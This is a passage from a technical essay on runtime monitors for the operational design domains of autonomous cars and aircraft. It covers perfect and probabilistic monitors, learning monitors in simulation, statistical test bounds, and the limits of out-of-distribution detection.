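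Sensors are imprecise, so the definition covers every execution that could have produced the trace. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's perception module reports the vehicle on the right, then in the middle, then on the left, as if it had crossed. But the reports are noisy, and four situations are compatible with them. In one, the vehicle is still in the middle while the aircraft is at its closest, which is very dangerous. If that situation can end in a collision within *d* steps, the trace is outside the ODD, even if the vehicle has in fact crossed safely.

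A situation must count as unsafe if a collision happens at any point in the *d* steps, not only at the end. Cluitmans used a simulator in which colliding cars passed through each other, so a car in the middle of a collision could be clear of the other one ten steps later. Such situations counted as safe until Cluitmans made the car stop on contact.

A perfect monitor for this domain would warn before every violation. Suppose *d* is 10 and the car breaks its specification at step 100. The trace up to step 90 is outside the ODD because a violation followed within ten steps, so the monitor raises an alarm by step 90 at the latest. Ten steps may still be too few for the car to stop, as Cluitmans points out. Torfah and colleagues base the horizon on the time the fallback takes. A longer horizon makes the domain smaller, because more can go wrong in twenty steps than in ten.

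### From the perfect monitor to the domain

A monitor computes a function *f* that gives each observation trace the value 1, meaning that the system is inside its ODD, or 0, meaning an alarm. The argument that a perfect monitor must encode the domain has three steps:

1. A perfect monitor makes neither of the two possible errors, so f(σ) = 1 exactly when σ ∈ ⟦D⟧.
2. The set of traces the monitor accepts, {σ | f(σ) = 1}, is therefore ⟦D⟧ itself.
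3. Anyone who has such a monitor can run it to find out whether a given trace belongs to the ODD. Anyone who can already decide this for every trace can use the same procedure as a monitor. Finding a perfect monitor is therefore the same task as identifying the domain.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on how the first step defines ⟦D⟧. If ⟦D⟧ stood for the developer's declared list, the same reasoning would show that a perfect monitor must encode that list. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a behavioural ODD to a declared one; that preference rests on the point about who gets hurt. The argument does show that a monitor can't be perfect for safety if it tracks a boundary other than the one around the safe conditions. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm when camera images look unfamiliar is perfect only if they look unfamiliar in exactly the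 situations where the car might fail.

A monitor encodes a domain if it draws the same boundary, whether or not it contains a description that a person could read. A one-line rule, an enormous lookup table and a neural network all encode the same domain if they accept the same traces. Torfah and colleagues treat explainability as a separate requirement and warn that it can conflict with accuracy, because a monitor with many inputs is harder to understand.

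*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* uses "perfect monitor" in another sense, to mean a monitor that reports precisely whether satisfaction or violation of a property has become inevitable. Such a monitor would raise the alarm too late for a car. If the car is sliding towards a lorry but may still miss it, a collision is not yet inevitable, so the monitor reports nothing. A perfect ODD monitor raises an alarm as soon as a collision within the horizon is possible.

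Nobody expects to build a perfect monitor for a realistic system. Torfah and colleagues consider reducing TaxiNet's surroundings to 16 times of day, six types of cloud, four levels of rain, eight intervals for the starting position, and the presence or absence of skid marks. A single observation could still take 6,144 values, and a good monitor would need finer divisions. To make sure a monitor was correct on every trace, they would have to search exhaustively through everything the system and its environment can do together, which they call unrealistic. The perfect monitor is mainly useful as a standard for judging real ones.

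### What a thermometer adds

Suppose the motorway feature can collide with something only when it drives fast on ice. To keep the example simple, assume also that neither its speed nor the road surface changes within the prediction horizon.

If the monitor receives only the speed, the trace "fast" could come from a dry road or an icy one. Driving fast on ice can end in a collision, so the trace is outside the ODD. A perfect monitor therefore has to raise an alarm whenever the car drives fast, even on a dry road.

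With a thermometer, the monitor can allow some of this driving again. Ice can remain on a bridge when the air is a little above zero, so we define "warm" as more than ten degrees, which in this example rules out ice. Every execution that fits the trace "fast and warm" is safe, so the monitor can accept that trace. "Fast and cold" is still compatible with ice, so the monitor has to reject it, even though many cold roads are dry.

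| Actual situation | Outcome | Speed only | Speed and temperature | Speed, temperature and ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, any weather | safe | accept | accept | accept |
| Fast, warm, no ice | safe | alarm | accept | accept |
| Fast, cold, no ice | safe | alarm | alarm | accept |
| Fast, cold, ice | possible collision | alarm | alarm | alarm |

All three monitors are perfect for the observations they receive, but they allow very different amounts of driving. The car is the same and fails in the same conditions each time; only the function *obs* changes, and with it the set ⟦D⟧. A perfect monitor thus identifies the safe conditions only as far as its measurements can separate them from unsafe ones. The monitor that receives only the speed encodes the rule "drive slowly", which does not show that the car has trouble with ice.

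The example also complicates the idea of a false alarm. When the monitor with a thermometer rejects fast driving on a cold, dry road, the alarm is correct under the definition because the trace is outside ⟦D⟧, but a passenger who knew the road was dry would call it false.

Something similar happened with TaxiNet. The first monitor of Torfah and colleagues received the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's initial configuration. In many simulations, the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor could not use weather and time of day to distinguish this stretch from the rest of the runway. When the researchers added information about skid marks, the new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on the marks, switched to a safe controller and returned control to TaxiNet afterwards.

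The ten steps also matter because the aircraft may recover from the errors that a small patch causes, while a long patch can take it off the runway. A monitor that received only the latest observation could not tell the two patches apart, so a short memory limits it just as a missing sensor would.

Engineers cannot simply derive the monitor from the safety specification, because the specification describes what happens, which differs from what the monitor receives. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that the car must not leave its lane or come too close to other objects. The monitor receives different information, such as the weather. Nothing in the rule connects rain with leaving the lane, so the researchers have to learn the connection from data.

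### One bad continuation in a thousand

The formal definition excludes a trace if any continuation breaks the specification. Cluitmans objects that the monitor would then have to raise an alarm even if only 0.1% of continuations ended in a violation, although it might be acceptable in practice to keep driving.

On a real motorway the difficulty is greater, because something can nearly always go wrong. A lorry in the next lane may burst a tyre and swerve into the car. If *C* includes this possibility, every trace in which the car drives beside a lorry is outside the ODD, and a perfect monitor would rarely let the car drive. Developers can leave burst tyres out of the model they use to determine *C*, but then the monitor's guarantee doesn't cover them. Torfah and colleagues add that people tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms. They recommend accepting both false alarms and missed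 dangers in a real monitor, but treating missed dangers as more serious.

The alternative is to raise an alarm only when the risk is high enough. Junges and colleagues weight each execution that could have produced the trace by its probability. In slightly simplified form, the risk of a trace is:

R(σ) = Σ Pr(τ | σ) · r(τ)

The sum runs over all executions τ that fit the trace. Pr(τ | σ) is the probability that τ is what actually happened, and r(τ) can be the probability that the system breaks its specification within the next *d* steps. The monitor raises an alarm if R(σ) exceeds a threshold λ. The researchers assume the worst case for behaviour with no known probability, such as whether the driver of the maintenance vehicle will cross the runway.

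If λ is 0, the monitor raises an alarm whenever there is any chance of a violation. In a model with finitely many states, where everything that can happen has a probability above zero, this is equivalent to the strict definition.

In the ice example, suppose that 5% of fast driving in the cold takes place on ice, and that fast driving on ice leads to a collision within the horizon 20% of the time. The risk of the trace "fast and cold" is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. With a threshold of 2%, the monitor accepts the trace, which a strict monitor would reject. (These figures are invented, and a threshold this high would be reckless on a real road.)

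However, the true risk is 20% when there is ice and zero when there is not. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) define an ideal monitor as the one with the smallest mean squared difference from the true risk. They stress that even this monitor may assess the risk wrongly, because its observations do not reveal the full state of the system. A monitor that receives only speed and temperature can do no better on average than to report 1%, which is a twentieth of the true risk on an icy road.

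With a threshold above zero, the monitor can no longer guarantee a warning before every violation. Even a low threshold can permit a lot of risk over time. If the horizon is ten seconds and the risk stays at 0.1% per ten-second interval, the chance of at least one violation in an hour is about 30%, assuming the intervals are independent. Cluitmans's exception for one continuation in a thousand is therefore reasonable only if such situations are rare.

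A probabilistic monitor also needs more information. Under the strict definition, developers have to know whether ice is possible on a cold road. To calculate the risk, they have to know how common ice is, which may differ between coastal and mountain motorways. The same car at the same temperature and speed could be below the risk threshold on one and above it on the other.

Skurka and colleagues deal with part of this problem by using ranges instead of exact probabilities and calculating the highest risk compatible with them. If between 2% and 15% of fast driving in the cold is on ice, the highest risk is 3%, and the monitor with the 2% threshold raises an alarm. The calculated risk is guaranteed not to be too low only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

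Someone also has to choose λ. A threshold on probability alone gives a scraped mirror the same weight as a fatal crash if both break the specification. Skurka and colleagues acknowledge that risk usually means probability multiplied by impact, and their definition can be adapted to include impact. On public roads, where almost anything is possible, some threshold above zero seems unavoidable. The boundary of the domain then depends not only on how the car behaves but also on estimates and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

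### Declared and safe conditions compared

The table compares a monitor that is perfect for the motorway feature's declared ODD with one that is perfect for its behavioural ODD. The situations are invented, and both monitors have all the measurements they need.

| | The car keeps its safety specification | The car may break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | Dry road at noon: neither monitor raises an alarm | Low sun on a wet road: only the safety monitor raises an alarm |
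| **Not declared** | Heavy rain on an empty, straight road at 60 km/h: only the list monitor raises an alarm | Black ice at 130 km/h: both monitors raise an alarm |

The monitors give different results in the low sun and the heavy rain, although each is free of errors by its own standard. Engineers who judged the list monitor by safety would record a missed exit in the low sun and a false alarm in the rain, but they would record no errors if they judged it by the list. An ODD monitor's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which domain the engineers measured it against.

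The low sun is the more dangerous case, but the heavy rain matters too, because there the safety monitor lets the car do something its developer has not authorised, which can be a problem even if the car drives well. For example, a developer may limit a robotaxi to one city district for business reasons, although it would drive just as safely in the next. The behavioural ODD includes the next district, so a monitor that tracked only safety would let the car cross the boundary.

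A vehicle could run both monitors and continue only while neither raises an alarm. It would then stop, or otherwise respond, in all but the first of the four situations. This avoids both the danger in the low sun and the unauthorised trip in the rain, but it also prevents some driving that would have been safe.

A developer who publishes a list of conditions in effect claims that the car meets its safety specification in all of them, which would leave the top right-hand cell of the table empty. This claim is true if the behavioural ODD includes every condition on the list.

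### What designers and regulators can read in advance

The behavioural definition has a drawback for designers. They have to choose cameras, tyres and training data before the system exists, when there is no behaviour from which to determine the domain. They need to know in advance whether the car is supposed to cope with snow, so they need a written list of conditions. The behavioural ODD can only be used later, to test whether they have achieved what they set out to do.

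The behavioural ODD poses a more serious problem for regulators, because every system is safe within it by definition. If the car crashes, the trace recorded *d* steps earlier was outside the ODD. This holds even for a system that crashes on every trip, whose ODD may be empty. A developer who promises only safety within the behavioural ODD therefore promises nothing. A promise of safety within a written list of conditions can at least be proved wrong, if the car crashes when those conditions are met.

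The developer can commit to a boundary by fixing the monitor before the car goes into service, because the boundary then cannot move afterwards. The developer can also put the safety specification, the available observations and the horizon in writing by then. If the car later crashes without an alarm at least *d* steps beforehand, the recording shows that the monitor missed an exit. A regulator could also ask how much driving the monitor allows, since a monitor that always raises an alarm would never miss an exit.

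This test is weaker for a probabilistic monitor. A crash without an alarm may be one of the rare crashes that the threshold permits, so it takes many trips to show that the monitor underestimates the risk.

The specification also needs scrutiny, even if it is only a few words long. A car that repeatedly passes cyclists with a few centimetres to spare satisfies the specification "no collision". Requiring more distance would exclude many of these situations from the domain, and loosening the rule would enlarge the domain without making the car any better at driving.

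Regulators can find out from the list, before the first trip, whether the car will operate in fog. They could also run the monitor on recordings of foggy roads, but if the monitor is complicated, this would give them examples instead of a rule. The list is therefore still more convenient for deciding where a car may operate, although the behavioural ODD is the better standard for deciding whether the list is right.

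The behavioural domain can also change when the list stays the same. Shakeri's *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* describes the ODD as a property of a particular vehicle system that changes whenever the system's sensors or design change. Researchers eliminated TaxiNet's trouble with shadows by retraining it on images from clear afternoons, so the network could work in conditions where it had previously failed. A monitor that was perfect before the retraining would have raised unnecessary alarms afterwards. If an update instead made a network worse in some conditions, the old monitor could miss exits from the domain.

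Luque-Cerpa and colleagues study a car in which this kind of change can happen during a single trip. The car has several learned lane-keeping controllers, and one may be more reliable in certain weather and another at certain times of day. A monitor selects the controller that appears safest in the current conditions and switches to a fail-safe controller if none appears safe enough. On the behavioural definition, each controller has its own domain, and the car can stay safe across a range of conditions that no single controller could handle. A developer who replaced one of these controllers would have to determine the new controller's domain, even if the car's declared list stayed the same.

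## Learning a monitor from simulated driving

To determine the domain of a new controller, a developer has to find out which observation traces can lead to a violation. Software could calculate this for a short program in simple surroundings. But many driving systems steer with neural networks, and engineers cannot work out from a network's weights where it will fail, so they have to treat it as a black box that they can only run.

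Nobody can run Cluitmans's trained monitor on every possible trace. It receives five measurements at each of the last five time steps, or 25 numbers in all. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁵ possible inputs.

Even a single trace is hard to classify as inside or outside the ODD, because much of the situation is hidden. One collision is enough to show that a trace lies outside, but to show that it lies inside, engineers would have to try every hidden situation that fits the trace and everything that could follow. They therefore cannot build a perfect monitor, so they aim for an approximate one with a measured error rate.

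### The learning loop

Torfah, Seshia and several colleagues published a method for this in 2022 and applied it to a case from autonomous driving. A year earlier, Torfah and colleagues had already trained the TaxiNet monitors on simulated data. The newer method adds a loop that searches for a monitor's mistakes and retrains it on them:

1. Engineers write a program in Scenic, a language for describing random traffic scenes. One such program picks one of 14 weather settings, places the car in the middle of a random lane, and puts another car 5 to 50 metres ahead.
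2. A simulator plays out many of these scenes and records what happens, including facts that the monitor will not receive on the road.
3. A labelling program cuts each recording into short windows of observations and marks each window by whether a violation follows within the prediction horizon.
4. A learning algorithm trains a classifier to predict the label from the window. This classifier is the first monitor.
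5. The engineers add the monitor to the simulation, along with a fallback such as braking, and run new scenes. They collect counterexamples, meaning windows that the monitor classified wrongly.
6. They add the counterexamples to the training data, train a new monitor and run the scenes again.
7. A conformance test compares the monitor's output with what actually happens in the simulated system. The loop ends when the monitor is good enough or stops improving.

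Cluitmans used Scenic alone, while Torfah's group combined it with VerifAI, a toolkit that can steer the search towards scenes in which the system fails.

With windows of five steps and a horizon of ten, if a crash occurs at step 100, the window from steps 86 to 90 is labeled "unsafe", while the window from steps 76 to 80 of the same run is labeled "safe".

Each label records only one continuation, whereas the formal definition covers all possible continuations. Suppose 100 windows look nearly alike, and safe driving followed 97 of them while a collision followed the other three. A standard decision tree follows the majority and accepts all 100, but the formal definition would require an alarm. Engineers can correct for this by giving unsafe windows more weight in training, though the result is still closer to a risk threshold than to a guarantee of safety.

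False alarms are much harder to identify in simulation than missed exits, which are easy to find because the car crashes. Once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can see whether it would otherwise have crashed. Cluitmans could not simply replay the same runs without the monitor, because the simulated driver uses random numbers throughout each run. A run that ends early uses fewer of them, so the next scene starts differently.

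Braking that prevents a crash can corrupt the training data, because the recording then contains an alarm but no violation, just as it would after a false alarm. If a labelling program treated the recording as a false alarm, the next monitor would be trained not to raise an alarm in a dangerous situation.

### What a test of the monitor guarantees

Before relying on a learned monitor, engineers want to know its true error rate *p*, the probability that it makes a mistake on a randomly drawn run. They can only measure the share of mistakes p̂ in *n* test runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

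Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the margin of error. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

With a margin of 0.01, this is 3.689 divided by 0.0002, or about 18,445 runs. If the monitor makes a mistake in 3% of them, the engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 2% and 4%. The bound doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so it applies to both decision trees and neural networks.

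| Independent test runs | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 percentage points |
| 18,445 | 1.0 percentage point |
| 1,844,440 | 0.1 percentage points |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds relatively few runs, for a total of 26,492 at the same one-point margin. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. When mistakes are rare, other calculations need fewer runs. For example, if a monitor makes no mistakes in 299 runs, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a mistake.

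The runs also have to be independent. A simulation of 300 steps yields almost 300 windows, but neighbouring five-step windows share four observations. Engineers who counted each window as a separate test could reach 18,445 with just over 60 runs, but the bound would not apply.

The engineers must also finalize the monitor before they draw the test runs, a condition that is easy to break inside the learning loop. If they retrain the monitor on the mistakes from a test, they need fresh runs to test the new version. Each new test also gives them another chance to pass by luck. To be 95% confident in the results of 50 successive tests together, they would need about 38,005 runs in each, roughly twice as many as for a single test.

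The result holds only for the distribution from which the engineers drew the runs. Suppose a monitor makes mistakes in 1% of ordinary runs and 10% of runs in hard rain. If one run in seven has hard rain, the overall rate is about 2.3%. On a road where it rains hard half the time, the rate would be 5.5%. Runs from a search that favours failures are useful for training but unsuitable for this test, because the search changes the distribution.

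In 2023 Torfah's group tried to lower the error rate by combining several monitors. According to Cluitmans, the group trained many decision trees and then either took a majority vote or used a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error, to choose the action with the least risk. The researchers tested the ensembles on a car whose neural network estimates its distance from the centre of the lane. They had trained the network on 99,000 images from a limited range of weather and times of day, so its training data left out some conditions. They found that the ensembles had an advantage in this case, and derived an upper bound on misclassification that falls exponentially as the number of monitors grows.

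Voting can reduce errors. If each monitor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of five is wrong 0.9% of the time and a majority vote of eleven 0.03%. But monitors that receive the same measurements tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if none of the eleven receives temperature readings, they will all accept fast driving on ice.

### How a monitor can look safe by stopping the car

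Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis, supervised by Sebastian Junges of the 2022 team, tests the loop on a small problem in which a simulated car with a simple lane-following program has to avoid one parked car. The monitor must predict a collision one second, or ten steps, ahead, and the car brakes when the monitor raises an alarm. Cluitmans ran the loop for 50 rounds in each of three scenarios, with 2,000 new traces per round.

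The monitor is a binary decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the parked car less than eight metres away?" Its inputs are the distance to the parked car from the front left and front right corners, the change in both distances since the last step, and the steering angle. The training algorithm chooses each question using the Gini impurity, the probability that two randomly chosen windows have different labels. If a share *p* of the windows is unsafe, the impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

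Suppose 30 of 100 windows are unsafe, so the impurity is 0.42. The question about eight metres splits them into 40 near windows, 28 of them unsafe, and 60 far windows, two of them unsafe. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.21. The algorithm compares many possible questions, picks the one that lowers the impurity most, and repeats this within each group.

The simplest scenario was a check that the loop works at all. The cars always collide if they are in the same lane and never collide if they are not, and the monitor also receives a measurement of whether they are in the same lane. The tree needs only one test, and no violations occurred in any round.

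In another scenario, the cars start at random places on the road, the driving car may drift into another lane, and the monitor no longer receives the lane information. After about 20 rounds the violation rate fell to almost zero, while the alarm rate stayed fairly steady. The tree had grown by about 70 nodes shortly before, which probably explains the fall.

In the hardest scenario, the driving car starts parked behind the other car and has to pull out around it, so it steers much more. Violations were again fairly rare, but towards the end of training the alarm rate came close to 100% in some rounds. In those rounds the monitor was stopping nearly every run, including many in which nothing would have gone wrong. Cluitmans notes that the monitors from the early rounds were arguably better, because the violation and alarm rates were both relatively low then.

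A final comparison gives these figures, as percentages of runs:

| Scenario | Collisions without a monitor | Collisions with the final monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane means collision | 27.40 | 0.00 | 27.40 |
| Random positions | 38.40 | 2.50 | 40.15 |
| Pulling out of a parking space | 35.48 | 5.40 | 74.13 |

The collision rate of a monitored system means little without its alarm rate. Even in the parking scenario, the monitor prevented about 85% of collisions, but it raised alarms in 74.13% of runs, when only 35.48% would have ended in a collision without the monitor. At least 38.65% of all runs therefore had an unnecessary alarm, which is about 60% of the runs that would have been safe.

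Cluitmans blames overfitting, in which a classifier adapts to details of its training data that do not matter elsewhere. The form of the tree's questions contributes to this. Whether the car will hit something within a second depends on how its distance compares with its closing speed, but each question tests only one measurement, so the tree has to approximate a sloping boundary with many small steps. In the parking scenario it ended up with 415 nodes and lost much of the readability that is the main attraction of decision trees. The difficulty of recognising false alarms may also have contributed, because a loop that finds missed collisions more reliably than false alarms will keep adding unsafe examples and make the monitor increasingly sensitive.

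The figures in the table come from the same scenes that supplied the first monitor's training data, so they are not the fresh sample that Hoeffding's bound requires. The car also had exact distance sensors and no neural network. Such easy conditions make the good results less impressive. They also make it more worrying that the decision tree, with one parked car and perfect measurements, had to stop most runs to be fairly safe.

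### Choosing between controllers instead of stopping

When a monitor rejects the only controller available, it can only switch to the fail-safe. The car that Luque-Cerpa and colleagues described in January 2026 has up to 15 neural controllers, so its monitor needs to switch to the fail-safe, which should be slower but verified, only when it rejects all of them.

The researchers assume that the probability of a violation follows a logistic model. For a controller *c* and a context ξ, written as a list of numbers, it is:

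Pr(violation | c, ξ) = σ(θ_c · ξ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each controller has its own weights θ_c, which the loop has to learn. The function σ turns any score into a probability. If one controller has a score of −1 in hard rain and another has −3, their risks are about 27% and 5%. The monitor selects the second controller unless its risk exceeds the developer's limit, in which case the fail-safe takes over.

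A contextual bandit algorithm learns the weights. In each round, it picks the combination of controller and context with the most uncertain estimate, simulates it, and updates the weights according to whether a violation occurred. This avoids wasting simulations on combinations whose outcome is already clear.

The theoretical guarantee bounds the regret, which is the largest difference in any context between the violation probability of the controller the monitor selects and that of the best one available. With high probability, the regret after *T* rounds is at most a constant times log(*T*)/√*T*. This bound is about one-sixth as large after 100,000 rounds as after 1,000.

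Low regret does not guarantee safety. If every controller fails in snow, the monitor has no regret when it selects one of them, and the car still leaves the road. The proof also assumes that the logistic model is true, although the researchers note that engineers can first process the context with a neural network to make the model fit better. The constant in the bound depends on 1/(q(1 − q)), where *q* is a violation probability, and this becomes very large when *q* is close to zero. The bound is roughly 16 times looser for a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs than for one that fails half the time. It would therefore be loose for controllers fit for public roads, which would have to fail rarely.

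The experiments use CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. In the steering scenario, each controller estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane from camera images, and a run fails if the car leaves its lane for more than 30 steps. A context combines one of 14 settings of weather and time of day, whether the car is at an intersection, and the distance to the car ahead in five bands, giving 140 contexts. The urban scenario adds pedestrians and more traffic. The controllers also set the speed, and a collision counts as a failure. The context also includes the distance to the nearest pedestrian, again in five bands, giving 700 contexts.

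In one experiment, the researchers trained each of 15 controllers for a single narrow context and then tested them in those contexts. A weighted average of the controllers' outputs failed in more than half of the steering runs and almost 90% of the urban runs. The monitor raised the share of successful runs by around 30% even without the fail-safe. With the fail-safe, at most 80% of steering runs and 70% of urban runs succeeded when the researchers tolerated unnecessary switches at a rate of up to 30%.

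When the same controllers had to drive in all the contexts, many of which they had not encountered in training, every method without the fail-safe failed in more than half of the runs. In the steering scenario, the monitor did slightly worse than a mixture of experts, a network that blends the controllers' outputs according to the context. It did better than the mixture once the researchers allowed 5% unnecessary switches. Selecting the best controller helps only if at least one of them is good, and otherwise the vehicle has to rely on the fail-safe.

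Controllers trained on all the contexts differed too little for the monitor to gain much by choosing between them. In the steering scenario, averaging them was slightly better than using the monitor without the fail-safe. Using 15 such controllers instead of one raised the success rate by only 3%. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each version, so by Hoeffding's bound each measured rate could be off by about six points. They used the same random scenes for all versions, which makes the comparison fairer, but a difference this small is still weak evidence. Having more controllers also reduced unnecessary switches at a given threshold, which is a clearer benefit.

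The problem from Cluitmans's parking scenario reappeared when Luque-Cerpa and colleagues compared their logistic monitor with a neural network they had trained on randomly chosen simulations. In the urban scenario, the network achieved more successful runs when they required a confidence of about 55% or more, but it did so by handing control to the fail-safe. By that point, its rate of unnecessary switches had reached around 47%, while the logistic monitor's was still zero.

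The logistic monitor selects a controller in about 4.5 microseconds, which is fast enough. Its more serious limit is that it considers only the current context. It can switch controllers when the car reaches an intersection or a pedestrian comes close, but it does not predict either event. The researchers leave prediction to later work.

### Learning the risk of situations that seldom occur

Rare situations are difficult for all these methods, because a few hundred simulations may contain only one or two. In February 2026, Skurka and colleagues addressed this by first learning a model of the system and then calculating the risk from it. They use a hidden Markov model, which consists of states that the monitor cannot observe directly, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probabilities of each observation in each state. They express the probabilities of moving between states as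 ranges, which produces the cautious risk estimates described earlier.

The learning algorithm narrows a range as it receives more data. Take the probability that a cold road turns icy, with a current range of 2% to 15%, and suppose that the algorithm gives this range as much weight as 100 observations. It then receives 200 new cases, of which ten involve ice. The new limits are:

lower = (100 × 0.02 + 10) / 300 = 4%

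upper = (100 × 0.15 + 10) / 300 ≈ 8.3%

(The figures are invented.) If the new data contradict the old range, the algorithm gives the old range less weight. The range stays wide for a transition that the simulations have rarely covered, and the monitor stays cautious there because it assumes the highest risk compatible with the ranges.

Conformance testing also helps choose which runs to simulate next. For each test trace, the method calculates the lowest and highest risk that the model permits. If the gap is too wide, it simulates more runs similar to that trace. Learning stops when the average gap is small enough. In one test, this approach produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but in another it made little difference.

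The experiments covered an aircraft landing near ground vehicles, two robots, and the board game snakes and ladders. Monitors with exact probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces in one robot test, usually by a small amount, but they rated some highly dangerous traces as safe in an example built around very unlikely states. The monitors with ranges almost always erred on the side of caution, and their false alarm rates stayed close to those of the best possible monitor with the same observations. They also did better than two methods that learn directly from observations without a model, although one of these was designed for systems without randomness, so that comparison is not entirely fair.

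The ranges are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities as the data grows, but only if the engineers have given the model the right states. Skurka and colleagues tested models with some variables missing, so the guarantee did not apply. With these models, even the cautious monitor underestimated some risks in the board game. A motorway model without a variable for ice would have the same weakness, however many simulations the engineers ran.

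The method may also be hard to scale to road driving. For a landing model with 10,760 states, every learning method the researchers used produced risk estimates far from the ideal ones, and learning a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. A model of a motorway with several lanes, changing weather and a dozen other vehicles would need far more states unless engineers simplified it drastically.

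### From simulated roads to real ones

Simulation is good for finding failures. Researchers can crash a simulated car thousands of times without hurting anyone, repeat a scene with one detail changed, and compare several monitors on the same traffic. Engineers can then check whether a failure found in simulation also happens in the real world. For example, after the simulated TaxiNet aircraft left the runway when it encountered long skid marks, they could test whether skid marks had the same effect on a real aircraft.

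A low error rate in simulation is weaker evidence because it depends on what the simulation contains. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' published program for their steering scenario uses a map of one town. It picks each of its 14 weather settings equally often, so it rains in six runs out of 14. All the settings are at noon or sunset, and none has fog, snow or ice.

If engineers know how often it rains on a real road, they can correct for rain by weighting the simulated results for each kind of weather accordingly, as in the example with hard rain. They cannot correct for night driving or fog this way, because there are no simulated results for either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes a similar point about formal verification.

 

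This 2026 paper explains that engineers verify a system against models and assumptions fixed at design time, but cannot completely anticipate the surroundings it will operate in. It proposes deriving runtime monitors and safety constraints from the verified properties that still matter during operation. If a monitor was trained without fog, a developer could add a written rule that raises an alarm whenever visibility drops below the simulated range.

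The fallback may also work better in simulation than on the road. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues use CARLA's built-in lane-following behaviour as their fail-safe, which steers the car slowly and safely through the simulated town. A manufacturer would have to build and verify a controller that does this with real sensors. If that controller fails in the same heavy rain as the others, switching to it achieves little. The contexts pose a similar problem, since a real car has to estimate the distance to a pedestrian from its own measurements, and its estimates may be poor in the weather where the monitor most depends on them.

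Simulated camera images differ from real ones too. A neural network may fail to detect the lane in simulated rain but detect it in real rain, or the other way round. Some of the labels would then be wrong for the real car, and running more simulations would not correct them. Recordings from real roads could, but they contain very few of the crashes that the classifier has to learn to predict.

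## The limits of the learned model and its training data

Recordings from real roads contain few crashes but plenty of perception mistakes. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested CenterPoint, a neural network that finds road users in LiDAR data (distances measured with laser pulses). The test used 6,019 frames from recorded drives and covered only the area up to 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. In 918 frames, or about 15%, the network missed at least one road user or placed it more than three metres from its true position.

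Such a mistake can happen while every condition on the declared list is met. The network can fail to detect a cyclist on a dry road at noon, and the path-planning software then receives no sign that anything is missing. A monitor that checks road and weather raises no alarm, and a monitor learned from whole-vehicle simulation may not either if its distance measurements come from the network that made the mistake. This is the main argument for also monitoring the inputs a model receives and the values it computes from them.

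### Three boundaries that do not coincide

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compare three sets of images that a camera might send to a model. The ODD contains images taken in permitted operating conditions. The training distribution contains images similar enough to the training data to have come from the same source. The model scope contains images on which the model is correct.

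Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write the scope of a model *f* as:

D_f = {x | f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the right answer for the image *x*. On this view, a perfect monitor accepts exactly the images in D_f.

The table applies the three boundaries to the motorway feature's camera network, with invented situations.

| Situation | In the ODD | In the training distribution | In the model scope |
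|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road at noon; the network detects a lorry ahead | yes | yes | yes |
| Dry road at noon; the network misses a motorcyclist half hidden by a lorry | yes | yes | no |
| Unfamiliar orange markings at roadworks; the network still finds the lane | yes | no | yes |
| A lorry lying on its side; the network does not recognise it as an obstacle | yes | no | no |
| A clear night, with night drives in the training data; the network detects every car | no | yes | yes |

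The half-hidden motorcyclist is the hardest case for a monitor, because the weather, the road and the image as a whole are all ordinary.

Cases like the night drive can arise in practice because developers often train on data that somebody else collected for another purpose. Dario and colleagues wanted to train a network to find runways in images taken during landing. When they compared a public set of 12,212 training images with their ODD, only 7,868 (64%) fell inside it, and they removed the rest. Their diagram places the training distribution entirely within the ODD, which reflects aviation authorities' advice on how to collect data rather than what they found in this dataset.

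### Why unfamiliar inputs are a poor stand-in for errors

Engineers cannot check during a drive whether an image lies within the model scope, because they would need to know the correct output for that image. Many researchers have therefore built monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that a network is reliable on images like those in its training data and unreliable on others.

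Guérin and colleagues object that any line between familiar and unfamiliar images is somewhat arbitrary. They took a network that classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly and brightened the photographs in steps. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At the first step the images already differ from the training data, yet the network is still right about four times out of five. Errors on labelled images can be identified without drawing such a line, by checking the network's output against the label.

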